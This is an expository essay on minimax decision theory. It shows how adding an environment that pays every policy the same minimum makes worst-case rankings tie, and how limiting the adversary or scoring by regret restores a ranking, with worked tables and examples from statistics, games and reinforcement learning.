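# Worst-case environments that ignore the agent: when minimax analysis becomes trivial, and how limits on the adversary prevent it

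## Agents, environments and the worst-case rule

Minimax analysis ranks options under uncertainty by their worst possible results, as if an adversary picked the circumstances after studying the choice, and selects the option whose worst result is least bad. Statisticians use it to choose estimators and tests. Game theorists use it to solve games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and researchers in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting and collecting rewards) use it to prepare agents for unpredictable conditions. The ranking depends heavily on which circumstances the adversary may choose. If even one of them makes every action lead to the same, lowest possible result, all options tie. To restore a ranking, the analyst has to limit the adversary, change the score or break the tie some other way.

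### Policies, environments and guarantees

An agent's *policy* is a rule for choosing its next action, and its *environment* responds to each action with an observation and a reward. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) defines a policy as a function from the history of past actions and percepts to a probability distribution over the next action, where a percept is one observation together with one reward between 0 and 1. An environment takes the same history plus the newest action and returns a probability distribution over the next percept. This definition is very permissive, because the environment's response can depend on the whole history and something the agent did in the first round can change the environment's behaviour permanently.

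Run policy π in environment μ and the two together fix the probability of every possible history, and so an expected total payoff, U(π, μ). The analyst then states an *environment class* M, the set from which the adversary may choose. A policy's *guarantee* is the lowest expected payoff it earns anywhere in that class:

G(π) = min over μ in M of U(π, μ)

(An infinite class may have no lowest value, only a limit, so the infimum replaces the minimum.) A *maximin policy* has the highest guarantee, and the worst-case rule is to choose such a policy. In terms of losses, the rule is to minimise the maximum loss, which is why it is called "minimax".

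A small table illustrates this with two policies, A and B, and two environments, L1 and L2. A third environment, D, in which A and B earn the same, comes later.

| Policy | L1 | L2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Someone who thought L1 and L2 equally likely would choose A, which averages 0.6 compared with B's 0.55. The worst-case rule selects B, because B always earns at least 0.5, while A can earn as little as 0.2.

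The worst-case rule comes from Abraham Wald. In a typical Wald problem, an experimenter inspects a sample of manufactured units and must decide whether to accept the whole lot. The right decision depends on the proportion of defectives in the lot, which the experimenter does not know. In Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), the experimenter knows only that the true probability distribution F belongs to some class Ω. Each decision procedure δ has a risk r(F, δ), which is the expected loss from wrong decisions plus the expected cost of experimenting. A minimax solution is a procedure whose largest risk over Ω is no greater than that of any other procedure.

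Ω serves as the environment class here. Wald treats it as given, so the analyst has to specify it before applying the rule.

Wald dated the basic idea to a paper of 1939 and the link with game theory to a later one, *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk* (1945). How much the rule owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper on games is disputed, according to Freeman's encyclopedia article *Abraham Wald* (2008). Wald defended the rule modestly, arguing that a minimax solution seems, in general, reasonable when no prior distribution over Ω exists or the experimenter does not know it. Although "we can hardly say that Nature wishes to maximize" the risk, an experimenter who cannot see Nature's choice may reasonably behave as if it did. This argument is fairly persuasive when every member of Ω is a real possibility, but much less so when Ω includes environments that nobody believes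 in.

### Who moves first, and why randomising helps

The definition of a guarantee assumes that the agent commits to a policy before the adversary picks the environment. In the table, an agent that must commit to A or B outright gets 0.5, because it plays B and the adversary replies with L1. If the adversary commits first instead, the agent plays its *best response*, the policy that earns the most in that environment. The best response earns 1.0 in L1 and 0.6 in L2, so the adversary picks L2 and the agent gets 0.6, which is 0.1 more than it gets by moving first.

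Randomising recovers part of that. Suppose the agent chooses its policy at random before it starts, playing A with probability p and B otherwise. Its expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.5p in L1 and 0.6 − 0.4p in L2. The first rises with p and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal, at p = 1/9, which guarantees an expected payoff of 5/9, or about 0.556. Adding a little of A improves on B's guarantee of 0.5, even though A alone guarantees only 0.2, because A does well in L1, the worst environment for B.

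Randomizing works only because the adversary knows the odds but not how the coin landed. An adversary that saw the coin would answer A with L2 and B with L1, holding the agent to 0.467 on average, which is worse than always playing B. The adversary does not need a coin when it moves second. Slivkins (2019) points out in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that some single reply is always among the best ones against a known mixture. The agent's payoff against a mixture of environments is an average of its payoffs in each, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them.

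Slivkins considers an agent that chooses among K options in each of T rounds, where every option carries a loss of 0 or 1. If the agent is deterministic, the adversary can work out all its choices in advance and, in each round, assign a loss of 1 to the option the agent will pick and 0 to the others. The agent's total loss is then T, the maximum. Because the losses assigned across all K options also sum to T, at least one option would have given a total loss of at most T/K if chosen in every round. An agent that chose uniformly at random would have an expected loss of exactly T/K against any adversary that assigns a loss of 1 to one option per round and 0 to the others.

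The adversary can also randomise when it is the one committing first. If it picks L1 with probability q, then A earns 0.2 + 0.8q and B earns 0.6 − 0.1q. These are equal at q = 4/9, and both are then 5/9. So an adversary that commits first can hold every policy down to 5/9, and an agent that commits first can secure 5/9, and the order of moves has stopped mattering. Von Neumann's minimax theorem establishes this for every finite game of the kind. Writing β for a probability distribution over environments, and letting π range over random as well as deterministic policies:

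max over π of min over β of U(π, β) = min over β of max over π of U(π, β)

One direction is easy, since moving second can never hurt. The substance is in the other.

The minimax theorem still holds when the agent acts over many steps rather than choosing once, if the states, actions, number of steps and candidate partners are all finite. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) show this in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, a study of agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners. In this finite setting, any random policy is equivalent to a random choice among deterministic policies. Expected payoff is linear in the probabilities of that choice and linear in β, which is all the theorem requires. The equality requires extra conditions when the sets of strategies are infinite, and Wald devoted a chapter to them.

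The adversary's 4/9 and 5/9 form what Wald called a least favourable prior, the prior under which even the best available policy does as badly as possible. Under fairly weak conditions, a minimax policy is also the best policy on average for that prior, so an agent following the worst-case rule behaves as though it held one particular, very pessimistic prior. But a policy that is best on average for that prior need not be minimax. In the table, A, B and every lottery between them earn exactly 5/9 against the 4/9 mixture, but only the lottery that plays A with probability 1/9 guarantees 5/9. Knowing the least favourable prior therefore gives the value of the game, but may not be enough to identify the minimax policy.

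### Other agents as part of the environment

So far the environment has been a single unit, but many settings where worst cases matter contain other agents. For example, a car shares the road with human drivers, and a surgical robot works with surgeons whose habits differ. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes multi-agent learning as replacing part of the environment with other decision-makers. Conversely, fixing the other players' policies and averaging over their actions leaves one agent facing one environment.

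In the formulation of Villin and colleagues, simplified here to one agent, the state moves from s to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a, b) when the agent does a and the others jointly do b. If the others follow fixed policies and choose b with probability π′(b | h), where h is the history they have seen, the agent in effect faces new transition probabilities and new payoffs:

P′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b P(s′ | s, a, b) · π′(b | h)

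r′(s, a) = Σ_b r(s, a, b) · π′(b | h)

Each combination of partners gives one environment, and a set of possible partners gives an environment class.

The table's two columns could come from a partner who either joins a task or stays out. Policy A relies on the partner, earning 1 if the partner joins and 0 otherwise. Policy B works alone and is slightly hindered by the partner's presence, earning 0.5 if the partner joins and 0.625 otherwise. A partner who always joins produces L1. A partner who joins one time in five produces L2, where A averages 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 and B averages 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.6.

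The h on the right-hand side of those formulas is a complication because other players may act on things they remember, in which case the current state s is not enough to predict the next step. *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) treats the other policies as a hidden part of the state. This makes the agent's problem *partially observable*, meaning that the agent sees only some of what determines the future. The same difficulty arises when an opponent draws one of several policies at random before play, because the agent cannot see which one was drawn. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) resolves this with Kuhn's theorem. If players remember everything they have seen and done, a single draw at the start is equivalent to suitable randomising at each step, and the averaging is valid once the state includes the relevant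 history.

The resulting problem can still be hard to solve. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (2025) studies opponents who remember only a limited stretch of the past. The enlarged state then needs to include only that stretch and the hidden policy, but computing a best response to a random mixture of such opponents is intractable in general.

Whether learning opponents can be treated as part of the environment depends on how "environment" is defined. In a Markov decision process, the standard model, the current state contains everything relevant and the laws of change stay constant. Learning opponents violate that. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns that treating other agents as environment in this sense is correct for a frozen set of opponents but incorrect for a training run in which everyone is changing at once. However, a learning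 algorithm is itself a fixed rule from histories to actions, so it still fits inside an environment in the broader, history-based sense. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) places no restriction on the other agents' policies and expressly allows them to be learning algorithms. The broad reduction fails only if the others respond to the agent's policy by some route other than its actions, for instance by reading its source code, because then no single μ exists to put into U(π, μ).

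### Adversaries that react and adversaries that do not

When an environment can include players who respond to the agent, it matters how much the adversary can do after play begins. Slivkins calls an adversary *oblivious* if the costs it sets do not depend on the agent's choices, and *adaptive* if they do. An oblivious adversary can be treated as choosing its whole table of costs before the first round. Adaptive adversaries model cases where the agent's actions change the environment. For example, a discount on a new product may create customers who later pay full price, and a redesigned website may alter its users' habits.

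An oblivious, or non-reactive, adversary picks an *unresponsive environment*, one whose behaviour does not depend on the agent's actions, although the payoff still may. For example, a small investor cannot move share prices, but her return depends on which share she buys. The partner who joins one time in five, whatever the agent does, is also unresponsive. A reactive adversary picks an environment whose behaviour does depend on the agent's actions. It can still choose before play starts, because a plan that specifies a reaction to every possible history is itself a single environment. Whether the adversary reacts therefore depends on which environments the class contains.

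An environment that reacts to the agent's earlier choices can be more powerful than one that fixes its payoffs in advance. Suppose the agent chooses left or right in each of two rounds. A reactive environment can give a second-round reward of 0 if the agent went left in the first round, whatever it chooses in the second, and 1 if it went right. A payoff table written in advance cannot do this, because its second-round entries depend only on the second-round choice.

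In some games, however, the adversary gains nothing by reacting to the agent. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2018), in *Online Learning*, study repeated games in which, each round, the agent announces a probability distribution over its moves, the adversary replies, and then the agent draws its move. They limit the adversary by listing the distributions it may use in each round. The limits range from none at all to a single fixed distribution for every round. In between are adversaries that must keep their moves within a budget, and adversaries whose choices pick up a little random noise before they reach the agent. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that in all these cases the adversary has an optimal strategy that ignores the agent's moves. The proof requires the score to be a form of regret, here the agent's shortfall from the best single choice in hindsight.

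## Why an environment that ignores the agent makes the worst case trivial

The most damaging environment an adversary can choose does not need to react to anything. Call it D, and let it pay 0 whatever the agent does. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2017), in *Achieving Privacy in the Adversarial Multi-Armed Bandit*, describe the same thing for an agent that chooses repeatedly among several options: an adversary gives zero gain for every option in every round. The agent's total looks bad, they point out, but no other agent could have done better. With D added, and with a row for the lottery that plays A one time in nine, the table becomes:

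| Policy | L1 | L2 | D | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| A with probability 1/9, otherwise B | 5/9 | 5/9 | 0 | 0 |

B no longer has a better guarantee than A, and the lottery no longer has a better guarantee than B, although L1 and L2 have not changed. Clearly worse policies also tie with them. For example, a policy C that earns 0.1 in L1, 0.1 in L2 and 0 in D does worse than B in both environments where the choice of policy matters, but it has the same guarantee as B.

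### The general statement

Take any environment class M in which each policy π has a guarantee G(π), and add a *payoff-constant environment*, meaning one in which every policy earns the same expected payoff, c. The lowest payoff π can now earn is either its lowest payoff in M or its payoff in the new environment, whichever is smaller:

G′(π) = min(G(π), c)

That is the whole proof. It covers random policies too, because a lottery over policies that all earn c must itself earn c.

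Adding this environment caps every policy's guarantee at c. Policies whose old guarantees were at least c now tie at exactly c, however far apart they were before. Policies whose old guarantees were below c keep them and rank below the others. Every policy therefore ties if c is no higher than the lowest guarantee in M, and nothing changes if c is at least as high as the highest.

Suppose D paid 0.3 instead of 0. A would still lose, because L2 still holds it to 0.2. B would fall from 0.5 to 0.3. A lottery that plays A with probability p never earns less than 0.5 in L1, and its payoff of 0.6 − 0.4p in L2 is at least 0.3 as long as p is no more than 3/4. So every mixture that plays A at most three quarters of the time would tie with B. Other values of c produce wider or narrower ties:

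| D pays | Highest guarantee | Probabilities of playing A that attain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 5/9 | 1/9 only |
| 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.04 to 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 to 0.75 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The distinctions among good policies disappear first. At 0.52 the analyst can no longer tell the best lottery from lotteries close to it, but can still reject playing A alone or B alone. The last distinction disappears only at 0.2.

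If the class of environments is finite and the agent has finitely many deterministic policies and may randomise among them, all policies can tie only if the class contains an environment like D. Suppose every policy, including the random ones, has the same guarantee g. Then the policy that chooses each deterministic policy with equal probability earns exactly g in some environment. Each deterministic policy earns at least g there, and their average is g, so each earns exactly g and the environment is payoff-constant. In the finite case, then, all policies tie exactly when some environment pays every policy the same amount and no policy earns less than that in any environment.

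This also matters for training. Villin and colleagues warn that an adversary choosing an agent's partners could pick only those with whom the agent gets the worst possible score, so the agent would learn nothing. They therefore assume a "non-degenerative" set of partners, meaning that for every combination of partners, at least two policies have different payoffs. With one agent and finitely many partners, the proof above confirms that this assumption prevents a complete tie, but it does not prevent the partial ties in the table.

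In infinite classes, the assumption is not enough even for that. Suppose each environment is a combination lock with a code of n binary digits, which gives a payoff of 1 if the agent's first n actions match the code and 0 otherwise. No lock is payoff-constant, because an agent that enters the right code gets 1. But there are 2ⁿ codes of length n, so any policy, random or not, enters at least one of them with probability 2⁻ⁿ or less. If the class contains locks of every length, the adversary can push any policy's expected payoff arbitrarily close to 0. Every policy's guarantee is therefore 0, with or without D in the class.

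### Ignoring the agent, paying a constant and paying the minimum

It is tempting to say that D causes trouble because it ignores the agent. That is roughly right as a description of D but wrong as a diagnosis, because three properties are in play and D happens to have all of them. D is unresponsive, in that it ignores what the agent does, and payoff-constant. It also pays the minimum, meaning that at least one policy earns in it the lowest payoff found anywhere in the class. A complete tie needs one environment that is payoff-constant and pays the minimum. Unresponsiveness is neither necessary nor sufficient, as four cases show:

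| Environment | Unresponsive | Payoff-constant | Pays the minimum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain, for a walker | Yes | No | Yes | The umbrella wins |
| A fair coin in matching pennies | Yes | Yes | No | Ranking unchanged |
| A maze with a walled-off goal | No | Yes | Yes | All policies tie |
| A saboteur who watches the agent | No | Yes | Yes | All policies tie |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with someone planning a long walk who would rather carry an umbrella only if it rains. Suppose the walker's payoff is 1 for a dry walk without the umbrella, 0.8 for a dry walk with it, 0.6 for rain with it and 0 for rain without it. Taking the umbrella guarantees at least 0.6 and leaving it guarantees only 0, so the worst-case rule clearly favors taking it, even though neither environment responds to the walker's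 choice.

Some theories of worst-case choice assume that the environment ignores the agent. The LessWrong post *minimax forecasting* considers agents that maximise their worst-case expected payoff in such environments, where they have no need to explore. Its main theorem concerns incomplete models, which describe some features of the environment and leave others open. If the environment fits one of the agent's initial models, the agent eventually earns at least as much as anyone could guarantee given that model.

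An unresponsive environment can still produce a tie among some policies. Villin and colleagues trained policies for three rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. One training partner always defected. Against that partner, defecting scores 1 per round and cooperating scores 0, so the policy's choice affects its score. The policy trained for the worst case mostly defected, and its average total over the three rounds was at least 3.00 with every training partner. A policy trained on an even spread of partners, which played close to "cooperate until the other defects", had a worst-case average of 2.00. Because the first policy's training had concentrated on the defector, it had not learned what to do when a partner cooperated. Another policy could match its worst case of 3.00 and do far better with cooperators, but the worst-case rule would rank the two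 equally.

The forum post *subagent perfect minimax* gives an even simpler example, in which the agent wins a dollar in the first step with some unknown probability and then chooses between a good action and a worthless one. In the worst environment the agent never wins the first dollar, so a policy that takes the worthless action only after winning has the same worst case as one that always takes the good action. Ties like this need a tie-breaking rule, but they are much narrower than the one D creates.

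In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. An opponent who tosses a fair coin is unresponsive and payoff-constant, since every policy has an expected payoff of 0 against it. The agent still has exactly one maximin policy, which is to show heads with probability 1/2. If it shows heads with probability h, it earns 2h − 1 on average against an opponent who always shows heads and 1 − 2h against one who always shows tails, and one of these is negative unless h is 1/2. Including the coin-tossing opponent doesn't change how the policies rank, because no policy guarantees more than 0 against the other opponents.

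The adversary's 4/9 mixture of L1 and L2, which gives both A and B a payoff of 5/9, works the same way. Adding this mixture to L1 and L2 as a single environment leaves all the guarantees unchanged. A good adversary often makes the agent indifferent between its options.

*An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014) proves this in a game where the agent picks an option x with probability p(x) and the adversary subtracts a cost C(x) from its payoff U(x). Large costs carry a penalty for the adversary, so the game is:

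max over p of min over C of Σ p(x)[U(x) − C(x)] + Σ p₀(x) exp(βC(x))

Here p₀ is a fixed reference distribution and β sets how steeply the penalty rises. At the solution, U(x) − C(x) is the same for every option, but only one policy is optimal. The adversary's best reply to a policy p satisfies p(x) = βp₀(x) exp(βC(x)). Since net payoffs are equal, p(x) must be proportional to p₀(x) exp(βU(x)). Against any other policy, the adversary would gain by increasing C(x) for some option.

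The fair coin also shows why the definition refers to expected payoffs, since the agent still wins some rounds and loses others. In a related exercise, Slivkins gives each of K options a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability in each of T rounds, so every algorithm has an expected total cost of T/2. In hindsight, the luckiest option's total cost is lower than T/2 by an amount of order √(T log K), but nobody could have identified that option beforehand.

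An agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, and in one of the possible mazes a solid wall surrounds the goal. The agent's steps still change where it stands, what it sees and where it can go next, but no sequence of steps earns anything. The maze is therefore payoff-constant at the minimum, and adding it to a class of solvable mazes makes all policies tie in the worst case. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, show that adversaries trained to minimise an agent's reward have an incentive to build such mazes.

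A small change to the payoffs makes this case worse. If the agent loses 0.01 for every step, the walled-off maze is no longer payoff-constant, because an agent loses a little by searching it and nothing by standing still. The worst-case rule then favours never moving, even if every other maze has an easy route to the goal. Dennis and colleagues give a two-environment example with the same structure. One policy earns 0 in both environments, while the other earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second, so the rule selects the policy that always earns 0. More generally, if every payoff in some environment is lower than every payoff available elsewhere, that environment alone determines the ranking, however trivial the differences within it. Checking only for exact ties would miss this problem.

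A lamp is off. The agent chooses whether to flip the switch, and then a saboteur chooses whether to flip it. The agent earns 1 if the lamp ends up on. A saboteur who watches the agent can flip the switch exactly when the agent has flipped it, so the lamp always ends up off. Every policy then earns 0 because the saboteur's behaviour depends entirely on what the agent does.

A saboteur who cannot see the agent's move is much weaker. If it flips the switch with probability q, the agent earns 1 − q on average by flipping and q by leaving the switch alone, and at least one of these is 1/2 or more. The saboteur therefore does best by setting q = 1/2, which gives the agent an average of 1/2 whichever move it makes. The agent can also guarantee itself this average by tossing a fair coin, so this saboteur does no more harm to the ranking than the coin in matching pennies.

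However, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) notes that whether an adversary reacts to the player matters only when the player randomises. A blind saboteur who knows that the agent will flip the switch can plan to flip it too, but an agent that leaves the switch alone earns 1 against that plan. So each deterministic policy has some blind saboteur that holds it to 0, but no single blind saboteur holds them all to 0. The earlier proof needed random policies because, without them, flipping and leaving would tie at 0 even though different saboteurs hold them there.

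An adversary must watch the agent to cancel its actions, but it can make those actions worthless without watching. A saboteur who smashes the bulb beforehand turns the room into D without looking at the switch. Villin and colleagues defend their assumption about partners as realistic for cooperative tasks. They describe it as restricting attention to reasonable partners, or to tasks where teammates cannot completely cancel the agent's actions. The second restriction would also need to rule out smashing the bulb, and it has to hold throughout training, since an adversarially trained partner may learn sabotage.

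### Is the worst-case rule useless over rich classes?

A broad enough class of environments already includes D, even though D looks like an unnecessary addition to a table with two columns. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider all computable environments, roughly those that a computer program could simulate, with rewards between 0 and 1. They observe that this class includes a "heaven" that gives reward 1 forever and a "hell" that gives reward 0 forever. Heaven is payoff-constant, but it doesn't lower any policy's guarantee, because no guarantee can exceed 1. Hell is D, so every policy has a guarantee of 0 over this class.

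From there the case against the worst-case rule needs five premises:

1. An agent should choose a policy with the highest guarantee over its environment class.
2. The class should contain every environment the agent cannot rule out.
3. An agent that knows little about its surroundings cannot rule out an environment that pays the minimum whatever it does.
4. If the class contains such an environment, all policies have the same guarantee.
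5. A rule that ranks all policies equally is useless for choosing among them.

The worst-case rule is therefore useless for an agent that knows little, which is the kind of agent it was meant to help.

The fourth premise is the result proved above. The third is hard to reject. A preference for simple hypotheses will not exclude D, which is about as simple as an environment can be, and experience does not help much either. One positive reward rules out an environment that always gives 0, but not one that produced the rewards seen so far and will give 0 from now on. The class of computable environments contains such an environment for every finite history, so the guarantee on future rewards stays at 0 however long the agent runs.

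The second premise is much easier to doubt. Leaving out D does not change what the agent earns there. The premise appeals to the idea that a guarantee ought to cover the situation the agent is really in, and removing an environment because it spoils the analysis looks like cheating. But suppose the agent ignores D, picks the best lottery for L1 and L2, and then finds itself in D after all. It earns 0, as it would have with any other policy. Leaving D out therefore requires no claim that D is unlikely. This defence works only for exactly payoff-constant environments, so it does not cover the combination locks, where another choice would have opened the door, or the maze that penalizes each step.

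The fifth premise applies to more than worst cases, because a class this rich makes other standards trivial too. A policy is *Pareto optimal* if no alternative does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. In the small table, C is not Pareto optimal, because B matches it in D and beats it in L1 and L2. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy, including C, is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments. Given a policy and a rival, they find a history after which the two act differently. They then construct an environment that replays this history, gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as the first policy would, and gives reward 0 forever otherwise. The rival does worse in this environment, so it cannot do at least as well as the first policy in every environment.

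Averaging over environments can also fail. Leike and Hutter consider an agent that has two possible actions at each step and cares only about its first m steps. For each string of m bits, they make a scrambled copy of every environment, which swaps the two actions at each step where the string has a 1. When all strings are weighted equally, the actions that reach the original environment are uniformly random whatever the agent does, so its observations and rewards have the same distribution under every policy. Each copy may respond to the agent, yet the average over copies is payoff-constant, and every policy is optimal for an agent that holds this prior. Leike and Hutter call the construction unnatural, and it requires a specially chosen prior. The worst-case rule fails more easily, because it is enough for D to be in the class, whatever else the class contains and however unlikely D is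 thought to be.

### What the defender's reply concedes

A defender of the rule can reply that the tie accurately describes the class, because no policy can guarantee more than 0 if the environment might be D. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a theory of agents that plan for the worst case within sets of probability distributions, makes a similar point in a 2022 podcast interview (AXRP, episode 14). Kosoy says it is "very hard to guarantee anything" in an arbitrary environment. An agent can have a guarantee if the true environment lies inside a stated convex set, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members.

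The reply is correct about guarantees, but Wald's rule was meant to select a policy, and a defender who welcomes the tie has agreed that over rich classes it selects none. The useful guarantees are now conditional, such as "B earns at least 0.5 if the environment is L1 or L2", because "B earns at least 0 in any environment" gives the agent no useful information. The defender must therefore justify choosing the smaller class, and the worst-case rule provides no way to do that.

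The reply also doesn't show that an agent that can guarantee nothing has no reason to prefer one option over another. B and C both guarantee 0 once D is present, but B is five times as good in L1, six times as good in L2 and no worse in D. An agent with no idea which of the three it faces still has good reason to prefer B. Averaging over the environments reflects this. If D has probability 0.99 and L1 and L2 split the rest evenly, B's expected payoff is 0.0055 and C's is 0.001. D adds the same amount to both, so it doesn't change which is higher, even when it is almost certain. The worst-case rule ranks B and C equally whenever D is possible, however unlikely D is.

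## Regret in place of payoff

A worst-case analysis can also fail without producing a tie. In *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, the economist Charles Manski quotes a 1951 objection by the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage called the worst-case rule "ultra-pessimistic" and objected that in some problems it implies that "no amount of relevant experimentation should deter the actor" from behaving as if in complete ignorance. His remedy was to keep the worst case but score regret instead of payoff.

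*The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972; first published in 1954) gives the example of a ladder that may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another has a payoff of −1 in either case. Using it has a payoff of 1 if it is sound and −10, because of injuries, if it is defective. The worst-case rule favors throwing it away, which is reasonable when there is no other information. Now suppose the owner can test the ladder for free, and the test is wrong 5% of the time whether the ladder is sound or defective. An owner who follows the test will sometimes climb a defective ladder, so the expected payoff if the ladder is defective is −1.45, compared with −1 for throwing it away untested. The rule therefore still favors throwing it away, even after the ladder passes. Following the test would tie with throwing the ladder away untested only if the test never passed a defective ladder.

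### A trial that cannot change the decision

The same thing happens in medical trials. Suppose the existing treatment pays 0 and a new one has an unknown average effect θ between −1 and 1. A decision rule δ turns the trial data into a probability of adopting the new treatment, so its expected payoff is:

U(δ, θ) = θ · E_θ[δ]

where E_θ[δ] is the probability of adoption, averaged over the trial results that θ could produce. Never adopting earns 0 for every θ. Any rule with some chance of adopting a harmful treatment earns less than 0 for that treatment, so its guarantee is negative. Never adopting is therefore the maximin rule. It is the only one, unless the trial has some result that a harmful treatment could never produce.

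The losses this avoids can be tiny. Suppose each patient in the trial either gains 1 or loses 1, and the hospital adopts the treatment if the average result is positive. With a single patient, the expected payoff is θ(1 + θ)/2, which has a minimum of −1/8 at θ = −1/2. With 100 patients, the minimum is about −0.015. That is still below 0, so the worst-case rule gives up a possible gain of 1 to avoid an expected loss of less than 0.02. A larger trial makes this loss smaller but never zero.

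This failure differs from the tie that D creates, because the worst-case rule makes a definite choice and sticks to it whatever the evidence. The class of environments includes a payoff-constant one, at θ = 0, where both treatments yield 0, but it has no effect because no rule could guarantee more than 0 even without it.

Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general version. A policymaker decides what fraction of a population should receive a new policy, after seeing data with normally distributed errors. Let W(0, θ) be the payoff from the status quo in state θ and W(1, θ) the payoff from the new policy. The theorem assumes that the new policy is no better than the status quo in at least one state, and that these states include the status quo's worst case:

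inf over all θ of W(0, θ) = inf over θ with W(1, θ) ≤ W(0, θ) of W(0, θ)

Under these conditions, keeping the status quo regardless of the data is maximin. No rule can earn more than W(0, θ) in a state θ where the new policy is no better, so no rule can guarantee more than the right-hand side. Keeping the status quo guarantees the left-hand side, which equals the right-hand side.

The condition on the worst case holds automatically if the status quo has a known payoff, as in the medical trial. It can fail if the status quo is at its worst when the new policy would help. Suppose the status quo yields 0.2 in an epidemic and 0.5 otherwise, while the new policy yields 0.9 in an epidemic and 0.4 otherwise. Keeping the status quo guarantees only 0.2, while always adopting the new policy guarantees 0.4.

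The theorem doesn't rule out maximin rules other than keeping the status quo. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that if both payoffs are unknown and could be arbitrarily bad, typically every rule is maximin, leaving them all tied again. Whether the maximin criterion ignores the trial or gives no recommendation can therefore depend on how much the analyst knows about the existing treatment.

Discarding dominated rules does not help much either. Montiel Olea and colleagues show that no decision rule, however eccentric, is dominated if even unlimited data could leave it unclear whether the new policy is better. For some range of states, the same data are compatible with the policy being either helpful or harmful. If one rule adopts the policy more often than another, it does worse when the policy is harmful and better when the policy is helpful, so neither dominates the other.

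### Scoring the shortfall

Savage proposed replacing payoff with *regret*, which is how much less a policy earns than the best policy for the same environment:

R(π, μ) = max over π′ of U(π′, μ) − U(π, μ)

*Minimax regret* selects the policy whose largest regret over the environment class is smallest. (The comparison runs each alternative policy from the start, so it allows for an environment that would have reacted differently. The literature calls this policy regret, to distinguish it from versions that hold the environment's past behaviour fixed.)

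In a payoff-constant environment, the best policy earns c and so does every other policy. Regret is therefore c − c = 0 for all of them, whether c is the lowest possible payoff or not. Since regret is never negative, adding such an environment can't change any policy's largest regret. In the worked table, D drops out:

| Policy | Regret in L1 | Regret in L2 | Regret in D | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
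| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.9 |
| A with probability 5/9, otherwise B | 2/9 | 2/9 | 0 | 2/9 |

Policy C, which tied with B when payoff was the score, now comes last. Under minimax regret, an agent that must commit to A or B chooses A. If it can randomise, playing A with probability p gives a regret of 0.5(1 − p) in L1 and 0.4p in L2. These are equal, at about 0.222, when p = 5/9.

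Minimax regret also works when some environments are nearly payoff-constant. In the walled-off maze where each step lowers the payoff by 0.01, an agent that searches for 20 steps and then gives up has a regret of 0.2. An agent that stands still has no regret there, but it has a regret of 0.8 in a maze whose goal is 20 steps away. If 20 steps of searching are enough to find the goal in the other mazes, searching has a lower maximum regret than standing still.

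Regret does not break the tie between policies when the class contains combination locks of every length. Each lock has a code that earns 1, so a policy that opens a lock of length n with probability 2⁻ⁿ has a regret of 1 − 2⁻ⁿ. No policy can remove this regret, so every policy has the same worst-case regret of 1.

In the ladder example, using a defective ladder has a regret of 9, and throwing away a sound one has a regret of 2. Always throwing the ladder away therefore has a maximum regret of 2, while following the test has a maximum regret of 0.45. The owner can lower the maximum regret to about 0.38 by using the ladder with probability 0.85 if it passes the test and throwing it away otherwise.

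In the medical trial, the minimax regret rule without any data is to adopt the treatment with probability 1/2, which gives a largest regret of 1/2. Data from one patient reduces the largest regret to 1/8 if the hospital adopts the treatment exactly when that patient gains. Manski finds that when each trial outcome is a success or a failure and the innovation's success rate could be anything, the minimax regret rule is close to choosing whichever treatment has the higher success rate.

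### Why the two remedies disagree

The analyst can leave D out and score by payoff, which selects B, or keep D in and score by regret, which selects A. The two scores disagree even when the class contains only L1 and L2, so D does not cause the disagreement.

The worst-case rule compares A's payoff of 0.2 in L2 with B's payoff of 0.5 in L1, a different environment. Regret compares the policies within each environment, where A is ahead by 0.5 in L1 and behind by 0.4 in L2. A's payoff in L2 is low partly because L2 is a poorer environment, where even the best policy earns only 0.6. A's regret there counts only the shortfall from 0.6.

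Suppose the agent received a bonus of 0.4 in L2 whatever it did. A would then earn 0.6 there and B 1.0. Their guarantees would be 0.6 and 0.5, so the worst-case rule would switch to A, even though the agent gets the bonus either way. Regret would not change, because the bonus raises every payoff in L2 by the same amount, including the best one.

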